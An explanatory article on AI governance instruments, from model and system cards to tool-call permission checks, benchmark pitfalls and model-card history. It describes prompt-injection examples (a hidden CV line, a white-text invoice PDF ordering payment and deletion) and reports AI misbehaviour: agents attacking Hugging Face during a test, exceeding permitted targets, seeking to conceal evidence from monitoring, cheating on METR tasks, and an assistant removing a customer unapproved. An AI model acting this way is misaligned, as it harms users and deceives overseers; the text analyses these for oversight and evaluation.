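# AI governance instruments, from model cards to controls on agents' actions

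## What governance instruments describe, require or block

AI governance instruments are the documents, rules and technical controls that developers, companies and public authorities use to track AI systems and limit what those systems do. They include short summaries of a model's test results, laws that require a developer to publish its safety policy, and a few lines of software that stop a payment. The early instruments dealt mostly with trained models. Instruments that deal with individual actions appeared as companies connected models to email accounts, file stores and payment systems.

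### Models, systems and agents

A *model* is the trained network itself. Most current products use language models, which take in text and produce text. A *system* is a model together with its instructions, filters, tools, monitoring and terms of access. Every system includes a *harness*, the software that passes inputs to the model, runs the tool calls the model proposes and returns the results.

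An *agent* is a system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and calling tools. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe an agent in computer security terms as a model that acts for a user by calling tools in a loop. Agents differ in how much they do without their user, and some researchers grade this autonomy on a five-level scale. The *developer* makes the model or product, and the *deployer* is the organisation that puts it to use.

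In an invented example, a company uses an agent to handle its invoices. The agent has five tools, which let it search files, read files, send email, pay invoices and delete files. The model inside the agent may also write poems for one customer and computer code for another. The model cannot pay anybody by itself. It can pay invoices here only through the system, which holds the company's bank credentials.

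Evidence about a model therefore does not apply to every system that contains it. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, by tairc, gives two examples. If a company replaces the model but keeps the same interface, the old test results may no longer apply. A company can also keep the model and add web browsing or the ability to run software, which changes the risks even though the description of the model is still accurate. Product names obscure the difference between a model and a system. The GPT-5 that OpenAI released in August 2025, for example, was a system with a router that chose between a faster model and a slower reasoning model.

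### One tool call, step by step

A *tool call* is a structured request by a model to run a named function with stated arguments. Suppose an employee types "Pay this month's invoice from the paper supplier" into the invoice agent.

1. The harness sends the model the employee's request, the company's instructions and a list of the five tools. Each entry in the list has a name, a description and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments that the tool takes.
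2. The model returns a tool call. The first one might name the search function, with the supplier's name as its argument; a later one names the payment function, with an invoice number, an amount and an account number. No money has moved yet.
3. The harness checks the call. Does the tool exist, do the arguments fit the schema, and do the company's rules allow it?
4. The harness runs the function and sends the result back, with an identifier that ties it to the call.
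5. The model receives the conversation so far, with the result added, and puts out either another tool call or a final answer. The harness repeats the round until no more calls come.

One invoice might take four rounds: search, read, pay, and an email to confirm.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* and OpenAI's *Function calling* each lay out this loop in five steps, and neither includes a step for permission. The application receives the call and executes it. Aalto University's course material *Function Calling and Tool Schemas* includes a check, in which the application inspects and validates the request before running anything. A deployer that wants to check more than the format has to add that check at the *enforcement point*, outside the model, where software can examine a proposed action before it runs. The payment exists only as a few lines of text between steps 2 and 4, so stopping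 it then leaves nothing to undo.

A tool's design can rule out some actions in advance. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. A refund tool, for example, can take no arguments and get the order number from ordinary code. The advice is about accuracy, but it also limits what can go wrong. If a payment tool takes only an invoice number, and the company's software looks up the account in its register of suppliers, the model cannot send money to an account outside that register, whatever it reads.

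Anthropic runs web search, web page retrieval and certain code on its own servers. The work is usually complete before the deployer's application receives the call, so a check in the deployer's harness comes too late to block it. The deployer can choose not to enable these tools, but the developer controls what happens inside each call.

### The Model Context Protocol

The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Without such a standard, every new data source needed its own custom connection, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. The Model Context Protocol project compares the standard to a USB-C port. MCP appeared in late 2024, and Anthropic gave it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in 2025, according to TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI*. The fifth version of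 the specification came out in July 2026, when Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported over 400 million downloads of the development kits a month. Automated builds can multiply downloads, so the figure is a poor measure of how many companies use the protocol.

In MCP's terms, the invoice agent's application is a host. It contains clients, which connect to servers that offer tools; a bank might run one server and an email provider another. Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless updates* shows a call in the new format, which names the method (a tool call), the tool ("search") and its arguments (a query for "otters"). The new version repeats the method and the tool's name in the message's headers, so that software along the way can route and govern traffic. The headers omit the arguments, so a gateway that reads only the headers can identify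 a call as a payment but cannot determine whether it is for €200 or €20,000.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification requires hosts to obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, but it also states that the protocol cannot enforce this. MCP defines the format of a tool call and leaves the host's developer to decide whether the call should run.

### Prompt injection and least privilege

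Results come back to the model as text, in the same stream as the company's instructions. This makes *prompt injection* possible, in which an agent reads text in a document or web page and mistakes it for instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a system that scores job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV that tells the model to disregard its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. Similarly, a fraudster could send the invoice agent a PDF with a line in white type that says the supplier has changed banks and tells the agent to pay the account below, then delete the file.

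In SQL injection, an older attack similar to prompt injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form. Engineers learned to prevent it because a database engine can keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation and only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text before it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never go away entirely, and he advises designers to limit what a system can do after an injection succeeds.

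An agent should not ignore every instruction from outside. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a tool's documentation changes an agent's behaviour by design. Similarly, an honest invoice that contains the line "please pay the account below within 30 days" gives an instruction from a stranger, and the agent's job is to follow it. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish wanted instructions from attacks by where the text came from and how far it changes the task. Current agents lack good ways to establish where text came from.

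*Least privilege* is the principle that an agent gets only the access its task needs. The same paper gives the example of an agent asked to comment on one issue in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent may open that issue and write in its comment box, but may use nothing else in the user's session. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write in the comment box, so its access should change. But by then its working text contains words from strangers, which could influence any new rule a model writes. Permissions are easier to set for a phone app, because it does a fixed set of things and the developer can settle them at installation.

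The invoice agent needs only search and read tools to answer a question about what the company owes. To make a payment, it also needs the payment tool, but neither task requires deletion. David C relays a stricter rule, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges drop to those of any party whose text it is processing. Taken literally, the rule would keep the agent from paying anyone while it has a supplier's PDF in its context, since the supplier has no right to spend the company's money. This would stop the fraud, but it would also block legitimate payments unless the company splits reading and paying between separate components.

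### Four questions to ask of an instrument

Instruments as different as a test report and a payment limit become comparable when one asks the same things of each:

- What is it about: a model, a system, an agent, a single action or an organisation?
- What force does it have: does it describe, require or block?
- When does it act: before release or during use?
- Who writes it, and who can check it?

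The first question covers single actions because an agent can do harm while carrying out a harmless task. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) commented on a press report about an AI assistant that a customer had used to book gym classes. The assistant booked classes beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had not approved the removal, and the assistant could not undo it. The gym could not have learned of the removal from any score for the underlying model. ASD had already covered this sort of unintended behaviour in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance it wrote with international partners. Under the guidance, organisations should keep human approval for high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*.

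Confusion about governance instruments most often concerns their force, meaning whether they describe, require or block. An instrument that describes records information and leaves the reader to act on it. One that requires sets a duty, which somebody can breach. One that blocks stops an action before it happens. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) draws a related distinction between descriptive and normative documents. The same rule can have different force depending on where it appears. "No payment above €5,000 without a manager's approval" is a requirement in a staff handbook. It is still a requirement in the instructions given to a model, which will follow it most of the time. It blocks payments only when it is in the harness, where software compares the amount with the limit. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that compliance most of the time is not enough, because a check that correctly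 refuses 99% of forbidden requests leaves 1% for an attacker to find and use.

The table gives the usual answers for each instrument.

| Instrument | About | Force | When | Written by | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation: tests of what a model can do and tends to do | Model, sometimes a system | Describes | Mostly before release | Developer or outside tester | Anyone with the same model and tests |
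| Model card: short document on a model's purpose, tests and failures | Model | Describes | At release | Developer | Readers, if they can repeat the tests |
| System card: document on the risks, tests and safeguards of a system as released | System | Describes | At release | Developer | Outside testers, in part |
| Safety framework: developer's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards | Model and its safeguards | Requires | Before release, and again as capabilities grow | Developer | Developer, and outsiders it admits |
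| Disclosure or audit law | Organisation, usually the developer | Requires | Before release and during use | Legislature | Regulators, courts, auditors |
| Agent card: structured record of one agent's abilities, limits and safeguards | Agent | Describes | From deployment on | Developer, deployer or outside researcher | Users, in part |
| Permission rule: allows a tool call, blocks it or sends it for approval | Single action | Blocks | During use | Deployer, often from a developer's defaults | Deployer, from tests and logs |
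| Human approval or automated review: a person or a second model judges a proposed action | Single action | Blocks | During use | Deployer or developer | Whoever holds the logs |
| Agent management: an organisation's own rules on which agents it runs, with what access and under whom | Organisation | Requires | Before and during use | Deployer | Internal and outside auditors |

Combining instruments doesn't change the force of each one. If a law requires a developer to publish a system card, the duty comes from the law, and the card still only describes. A safety framework requires safeguards of the company that wrote it, but that company can also rewrite it. The last column matters because most of the documents that describe come from the party they are about. tairc says a model card is a disclosure and not a certification, and the same caution applies to a system card. Permission rules and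 reviews can stop an action outright, but the evidence of how often they do so correctly is in private logs.

### Two senses of "layer"

Writers on AI governance use "layer" both for instruments introduced one after another and for safeguards that operate at the same time. The second sense comes from computer security, where "defence in depth" means that an attacker who gets past one barrier meets another. Christodorescu and colleagues sort safeguards for agents into three such layers. At the model level, training makes the model more resistant to attack. At the system level, software isolates the tools and restricts what the agent can do, in case the model fails. At the user level, people approve sensitive actions and examine the records. All three can affect the same payment within a minute. When the fraudulent PDF reaches the invoice agent, the model may disregard the hidden line, the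 harness may block payment to an unknown account, and a manager may decline to approve it.

Governance instruments arose in sequence, but they do not necessarily operate together. A permission rule works the same whether or not a model card exists. A deployer can have full documentation from the developer and no check on payments, or strict payment checks around a model that nobody has documented. An instrument's age also does not indicate its position in the stack. Least privilege is decades older than language models, yet it applies to an agent's actions as they happen.

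Safeguards that operate at the same time may add less protection than expected if they tend to fail on the same cases. Two checks that each miss one bad payment in ten would together miss one in a hundred if their failures were independent. But if both checks are language models that read the same PDF, the same hidden line can get past both, and the combined miss rate can stay close to one in ten.

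## Model evaluations

A *model evaluation* is a test that scores a model on a set of tasks. Many evaluations use a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that people can compare models. Each score applies to a specific model version, harness, set of tasks and scoring rule. If any of these four changes, a claim about the model's performance needs new evidence.

Headlines about model evaluations tend to give the model and its score but omit the test conditions. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes some of the conditions. OpenAI ran Astra at the "xhigh" reasoning setting and compared it with Fable at its maximum setting. Astra's score covered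 all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113 because the leaderboard left out nine that used a fallback model. Those nine tasks are 7% of the set, enough to move an average by several points. The scoring rule also gave partial credit, so the result does not show how often either model finished an assignment.

### Capability, conduct and safeguards

A capability test measures whether a model can do something. One example in the same article is AA-AnalystAgent, a benchmark of questions about real spreadsheets and reports. In one task, the model must work out what California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the tester failed to bring it out.

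A test of conduct measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. OpenAI built one after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, during a test in July 2026. The new test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. These are OpenAI's own figures for its own models. In the sentence reporting them, OpenAI specifies that the production safeguards were off for Sol but doesn't specify this for Astra, so the two models may have run under different conditions.

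A test of safeguards checks whether the protections around a model hold. The protections must be switched on, and a person or a misbehaving model must try to get past them. In its June assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, considered one such protection, OpenAI's monitoring of the agents it runs internally. METR reasoned from incidents that OpenAI had found and shared, rather than attacking the monitoring itself. These included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught these incidents, but they don't show how many others were missed. METR adds that a future model with a cleaner record might have learned to evade the monitor. It considers this impossible to check with an ordinary test before release, because the tester would need deep access to the developer's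 internal systems.

The three kinds of test call for different set-ups. A test of whether a model can break into a server should remove the filters that would stop it, while a test of whether the product will do so should leave them on. A further difficulty with conduct tests is that a model may recognise the test and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment.

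### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve every game. In September 2026 the benchmark's maker, ARC Prize, ran GPT-6 Astra on it in two harnesses and published both results on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models. It gives the model all the information it needs to solve a game, but the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to keep earlier work available. The best scores with the two harnesses were 62.7% and 99.9%, respectively, but they come from different settings of reasoning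 effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. Comparing scores within a row of the table is therefore fairer.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher in OpenAI's harness with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, while the one that scored 62.7% cost $26,000. The runs used the same model but differed in how much of its earlier thinking it still had when it chose its next move.

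OpenAI had pointed to this effect in July, before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Yet at Astra's release, many reports compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Readers of those reports would credit the new model with an improvement that came partly from the software around it. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this mistake.

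Both scores are valid. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with its developer's own tools. It now publishes both scores, with labels. Neither score predicts how a model will perform in a harness that a company builds itself.

### Time horizons and the scoring of cheating

The scoring rule can matter even more than the harness. METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, which expresses the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete as the number of hours they take humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length,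 using estimates for the rest. It then runs an agent six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

The curve is logistic and has two parameters. One can write it as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. For an 80% chance, t must equal h × 0.25^(1/β), so if β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

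A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours. People often misread it as the time an agent can work alone, but an agent usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person does. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on each task. Nearly all the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

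In June 2026 METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol through this procedure and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same basic harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

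| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR called none of these estimates robust. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, and gives a figure far above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers its tasks unreliable. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval runs to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR also believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can change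 how much the model cheats.

METR concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and did not meet the threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the text before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

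Smaller choices also matter once models solve most of a test. When METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake in March, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described research-related capabilities as both growing and harder to measure. METR had by then added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. This fits the commentator Naam's complaint, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark right or wrong and so overstate what AI does in messier work.

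### When the marking is wrong

Automatic marking can fail even on tasks that seem to suit it. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark from 2023, uses real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the code from before the repair, and must write a fix. Hidden tests then check that the fix works and that nothing else has broken. OpenAI had expert engineers review 1,699 of these problems, and in 2024 it published 500 that they judged sound as SWE-bench Verified.

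Two years later OpenAI audited part of that set again. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these problems had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. In one problem from the project pylint, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, whose name the description never gives, so a correct fix that names the function something else fails. In a problem from the project sympy, the description covers one bug, but the tests check fixes for three.

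The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model had struggled with, not to all 500. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. If no model could pass those, the highest possible score would be around 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so much of their remaining shortfall was due to flaws in the test.

OpenAI also found that *contamination*, the presence of material about the answers in a model's training data, could inflate scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, required a parameter that the description did not clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the later Django release that introduced it. When OpenAI probed models from three developers, each could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem's text for some tasks. A score on SWE-bench Verified therefore reflected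 both correct fixes marked wrong and remembered answers marked right, and nobody could tell from the score alone how much each had affected it.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation within months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 as possibly broken. Agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. From these results, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is faulty. Some tests were again too strict, but others were too lax and passed incomplete fixes. Human reviewers found overly lax tests more than twice as often as the agents did.

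Models had meanwhile climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% on these tasks in eight months. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, the lower of the two counts, a model that solved every sound task would score only 72.6%. More than 7 points of the top score must then come from broken tasks, or more than 14 on the engineers' count. Lax tests could account for some of these points, and copying could account for more. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' edit histories.

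### Evaluation Cards

A reader can only spot problems like these if the report of a score includes its configuration. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, propose a common record for this purpose. The proposal adds few fields of its own. It joins two existing collections, one of benchmark descriptions and one of test results, and attaches information about the model. For each result the combined record has a place for:

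- who ran the test, and whether that was the model's developer
- the generation settings, such as the limit on the length of the output and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is
- for tests of agents, the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run
- the benchmark's purpose, scoring method, intended uses and known limitations

Every score also gets a path with five levels. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" is recorded under the MATH family, the Artificial Analysis collection, the MATH-500 benchmark, the advanced section, and the accuracy metric. Software then checks whether someone could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources are comparable. Given both of Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results, it should flag the gap between them, which exceeds the 5% threshold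 for a warning.

Reuel and colleagues applied the scheme to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, at least one setting needed for a rerun was missing. Results on agent benchmarks always lacked the evaluation plan and limits. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported results for a pair, the developer's entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsider's contained 16.6% on average. Where several organisations had reported comparable scores, the scores differed by more than the threshold in about half of the groups. For GPT-5 on MATH-500, they ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

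The median benchmark filled only 10.7% of the documentation fields, but this low figure reflects gaps in the tool's collection at least as much as the habits of benchmark makers. The tool had a matching description for just 211 of its 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93%, compared with 11% for those without. The software that matches different names for the same benchmark was right in only 77.4% of a sample, and Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that such errors could create false disagreements. The absence of rerun settings is harder to explain by these problems, although a setting that a developer published in an appendix would count as missing if it never reached the collection.

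A complete card can still describe a bad test. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of quality, although it measures only how fully the card is filled in. A card for SWE-Bench Pro could have had every field filled in while the benchmark contained the same broken tasks. The cards don't yet have a structured field for contamination, and they omit decisions that leave no published trace, such as trial runs. The cards also include no judgment of whether a score is good enough, because that depends on the use.

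### Testing the invoice agent

Published results mainly help the company with the invoice agent choose a model. A model that fails at spreadsheets or often exceeds its permission is a poor candidate. The scores give little guidance on how many payments will go wrong. In a January post published by METR (2026), one of the time horizon's creators cautions that a 50% horizon of a given length does not mean people can delegate tasks of that length. Some work is worth automating only above 98% reliability, especially where mistakes are costly and hard to notice. Payments are like this, and even 98% may be too low, since a company with 400 invoices a month would make about eight errors.

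The spreadsheet result shows that an average can hide large differences between agents. An agent with an independent 91% chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt gets about 62.5% of the questions right on all five attempts. So does an agent that always succeeds on 62.5% of the questions and never gets any of the others right five times in a row. The second agent is much easier to manage, because the company can find out which invoices it mishandles and give those to a person.

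Results also depend on how the agent accesses the bank. The January post reports that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks, partly because models read screens poorly. Newer models do better, but a model that calls a payment function reliably may still be worse at clicking through a bank's website.

A test of the assembled agent would use the company's real instructions, tools and payment rules, connected to a dummy bank account. The test set would include ordinary invoices, duplicates, an amount above the limit, a supplier that really has changed banks, and the fraudulent PDF with its line in white type. The company should check the results in the account and the file store, since the agent's closing message may report a success that did not happen. It should count both payments the agent should have refused and valid invoices it failed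 to pay, because an agent that refused every invoice would score perfectly on the first measure alone. The logs would show whether the model ignored the hidden line or the harness stopped the payment, which a test of the model alone cannot show.

The number of trials limits what the company can conclude. If an agent makes no mistakes in n independent trials, its true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 300 trials without a mistake put the rate below about 1%. That holds only for invoices like those in the test. A fraudster will look for an unusual invoice that gets past the agent, so the company also needs testers who try to defeat the agent and adjust their attempts as they learn. The company has to repeat the tests after a new model version, a reworded instruction or an additional tool.

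## Model cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the *model card*, a one- to two-page record of a model's purpose, tests and failures, to accompany every released model. Eight of the nine researchers worked at Google. They posted the paper in 2018 and published it at a conference in January 2019.

Model cards were a response to failures discovered only after companies had put models to use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition software could not detect her face. Her later research with others showed that such software made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Buyers had little chance of learning this from the models' documentation, if there was any. By contrast, makers of electronic components publish datasheets on how a part performs under different test conditions, and in 1998 the US Food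 and Drug Administration began to require separate clinical trial results by age, race and gender.

### The nine sections

Mitchell and colleagues filled in a card for a model that detects whether a person in a photo is smiling. The table lists each section's purpose and its contents in the smile detector's card.

| Section | Purpose | Smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model Details | Who made the model, when, and which version and type it is | Neural network, version 1, by researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018 |
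| Intended Use | Uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses to avoid | Cartoon smiles on photos, descriptions for blind people, finding smiling photos; not for detecting emotions |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may change the results | Gender and age tested; race, skin type, camera and lighting relevant but untested |
| Metrics | Which measures of error the developer chose, and at what threshold | Four error rates at a threshold of 0.5 |
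| Evaluation Data | Which data the developer tested on, and why | Test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photos |
| Training Data | What the model learned from, as far as the developer can disclose it | Training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative Analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Error rates by gender, by age and by both together |
| Ethical Considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps taken against them | The faces belong to public figures |
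| Caveats and Recommendations | Remaining gaps and advice | No labels for race or skin type; only two gender categories |

The demand for results broken down by combinations of groups goes back to a 1976 lawsuit. Emma DeGraffenreid claimed that General Motors discriminated against Black women in hiring. The judges saw no discrimination because the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories. But the secretaries were all white, and the Black factory workers were all men. Separate figures for women and for Black employees would have looked acceptable, and only figures broken down by both race and gender would have shown the problem.

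### Error rates in the smile detector

The smile detector can be wrong in two ways. It can label an unsmiling face as smiling (a false positive, FP) or miss a real smile (a false negative, FN). With the correct answers, the true positives (TP) and true negatives (TN), these give four error rates:

- The false positive rate, FP/(FP+TN), is the share of unsmiling faces that the model labels as smiling.
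- The false negative rate, FN/(FN+TP), is the share of smiling faces that it misses.
- The false discovery rate, FP/(FP+TP), is the share of its "smiling" labels that are wrong.
- The false omission rate, FN/(FN+TN), is the share of its "not smiling" labels that are wrong.

The card explains the false discovery rate loosely, which could lead a reader to divide by the wrong total. At the 0.5 threshold, all four error rates were between 0.04 and 0.14. The false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for other groups, so the model was wrong more often when it labelled an older man as smiling. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate.

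An average hides such a gap, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the model labels 50 faces in each of two groups as smiling. In the first group, 7 labels are wrong, a false discovery rate of 14%. In the second, 2 are wrong, a rate of 4%. A card with only the overall figure would report 9%, since 9 of the 100 labels are wrong. The average also depends on the relative sizes of the groups. If the second group had 450 labels at the same 4% rate, the overall rate would fall to 5% (25 errors in 500 labels), while the first group's rate would still be 14%.

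Estimates for small groups are imprecise. With 50 labels each, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 7% to 26% for the first group and from 1% to 13% for the second, so they overlap and the gap might be due to chance. Mitchell and colleagues therefore ask for confidence intervals, which matter more as a developer divides the test data into smaller combinations of groups.

Different groups care about different error rates. A company that runs surveillance cameras may want a low false negative rate so that it misses few people, while the people on camera may care more about false positives. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers list all the error rates and explain which they prioritized.

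### The toxicity classifier and the need for updates

The second example is a card for a model that scores how likely people are to find an online comment toxic. Jigsaw, a Google unit, developed the model in 2017 for its Perspective API. The researchers tested it on artificial sentences built from templates, swapping one identity term for another. For each term, they measured how well the scores separated toxic from harmless sentences. Real comments would have made a poor test, because people direct a disproportionate amount of abuse at certain groups. A model trained on such comments can associate a group's name itself with toxicity.

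Version 1 of Jigsaw's toxicity classifier did badly on comments containing several terms, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual". After users reported the problem, Jigsaw changed the model, and version 5 performed much more evenly across the terms. A card for either version would have misdescribed the other, and version 5's card would have falsely reassured anyone still using version 1. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that developers should update the card with each release. They also suggest that a card at the first launch might have helped the team find the fault sooner, which is plausible only if the team had thought to test those terms.

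### What developers fill in

Hugging Face adopted the format and displays a card on each model's page. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 models that were on the site in October 2022. Only 32,111 of them, or 43%, had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

Liang and colleagues used keywords to detect which sections each card contained. Training sections were the most common, appearing in 74.3% of cards. Limitations appeared in 17.4%, evaluation in 15.4% and environmental impact in 2.0%. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% of cards had a limitations section and 47% had an evaluation section. Developers who reported evaluation results tended to give one figure for the whole test set and mostly omitted the breakdown by group, which had been the main purpose of the original proposal.

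Later counts used different samples and methods. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports how complete 100 Hugging Face cards were. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) searched the documentation of the 500 most downloaded models for safety-related terms. The largest count, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), used a tool that extracts information from a model's page into a standard inventory, similar to a list of ingredients.

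| Study | Sample | Share of sample with each item |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards, October 2022 | Training 74%, limitations 17%, evaluation 15% |
| *AI Transparency Atlas* | 100 cards, 2025 | Evaluation metrics over 90%, out-of-scope uses about 60%, interpretability about 20% |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded models, January 2026 | A card 99.6%, safety content 75%, a use policy 21% |
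| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads, 2026 | Datasets 39%, limitations 17%, safety-risk assessment 10% |

The table does not show that evaluation reporting rose from 15% to 90% in three years, because a sample of 100 cards is weak evidence about the whole site and the methods differed. In both large counts, about 17% of cases had a statement of limitations, which suggests little progress, though these methods differed too. Erfan and colleagues' tool found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models. That cannot be right, because Liang and colleagues had found many such sections and analysed their contents. The tool probably failed to extract them, and it may have missed some statements of limitations too.

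A keyword count has the opposite weakness, because it also counts empty phrases. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often consist of a general disclaimer, such as a statement that the model may generate harmful content. Readers can't learn from such a statement what tests the developer ran, what failures appeared or how much effort it took to cause them.

### Do better cards raise downloads?

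Developers would have a stronger reason to write good cards if users preferred well-documented models. Liang and colleagues tested this with 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee wrote new cards for them, which averaged about 600 words and took 40 minutes each. The researchers measured how downloads changed from the three weeks before the new cards to the three weeks after, both for these models and for 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. They estimated the effect as the change in the first group minus the change in the second.

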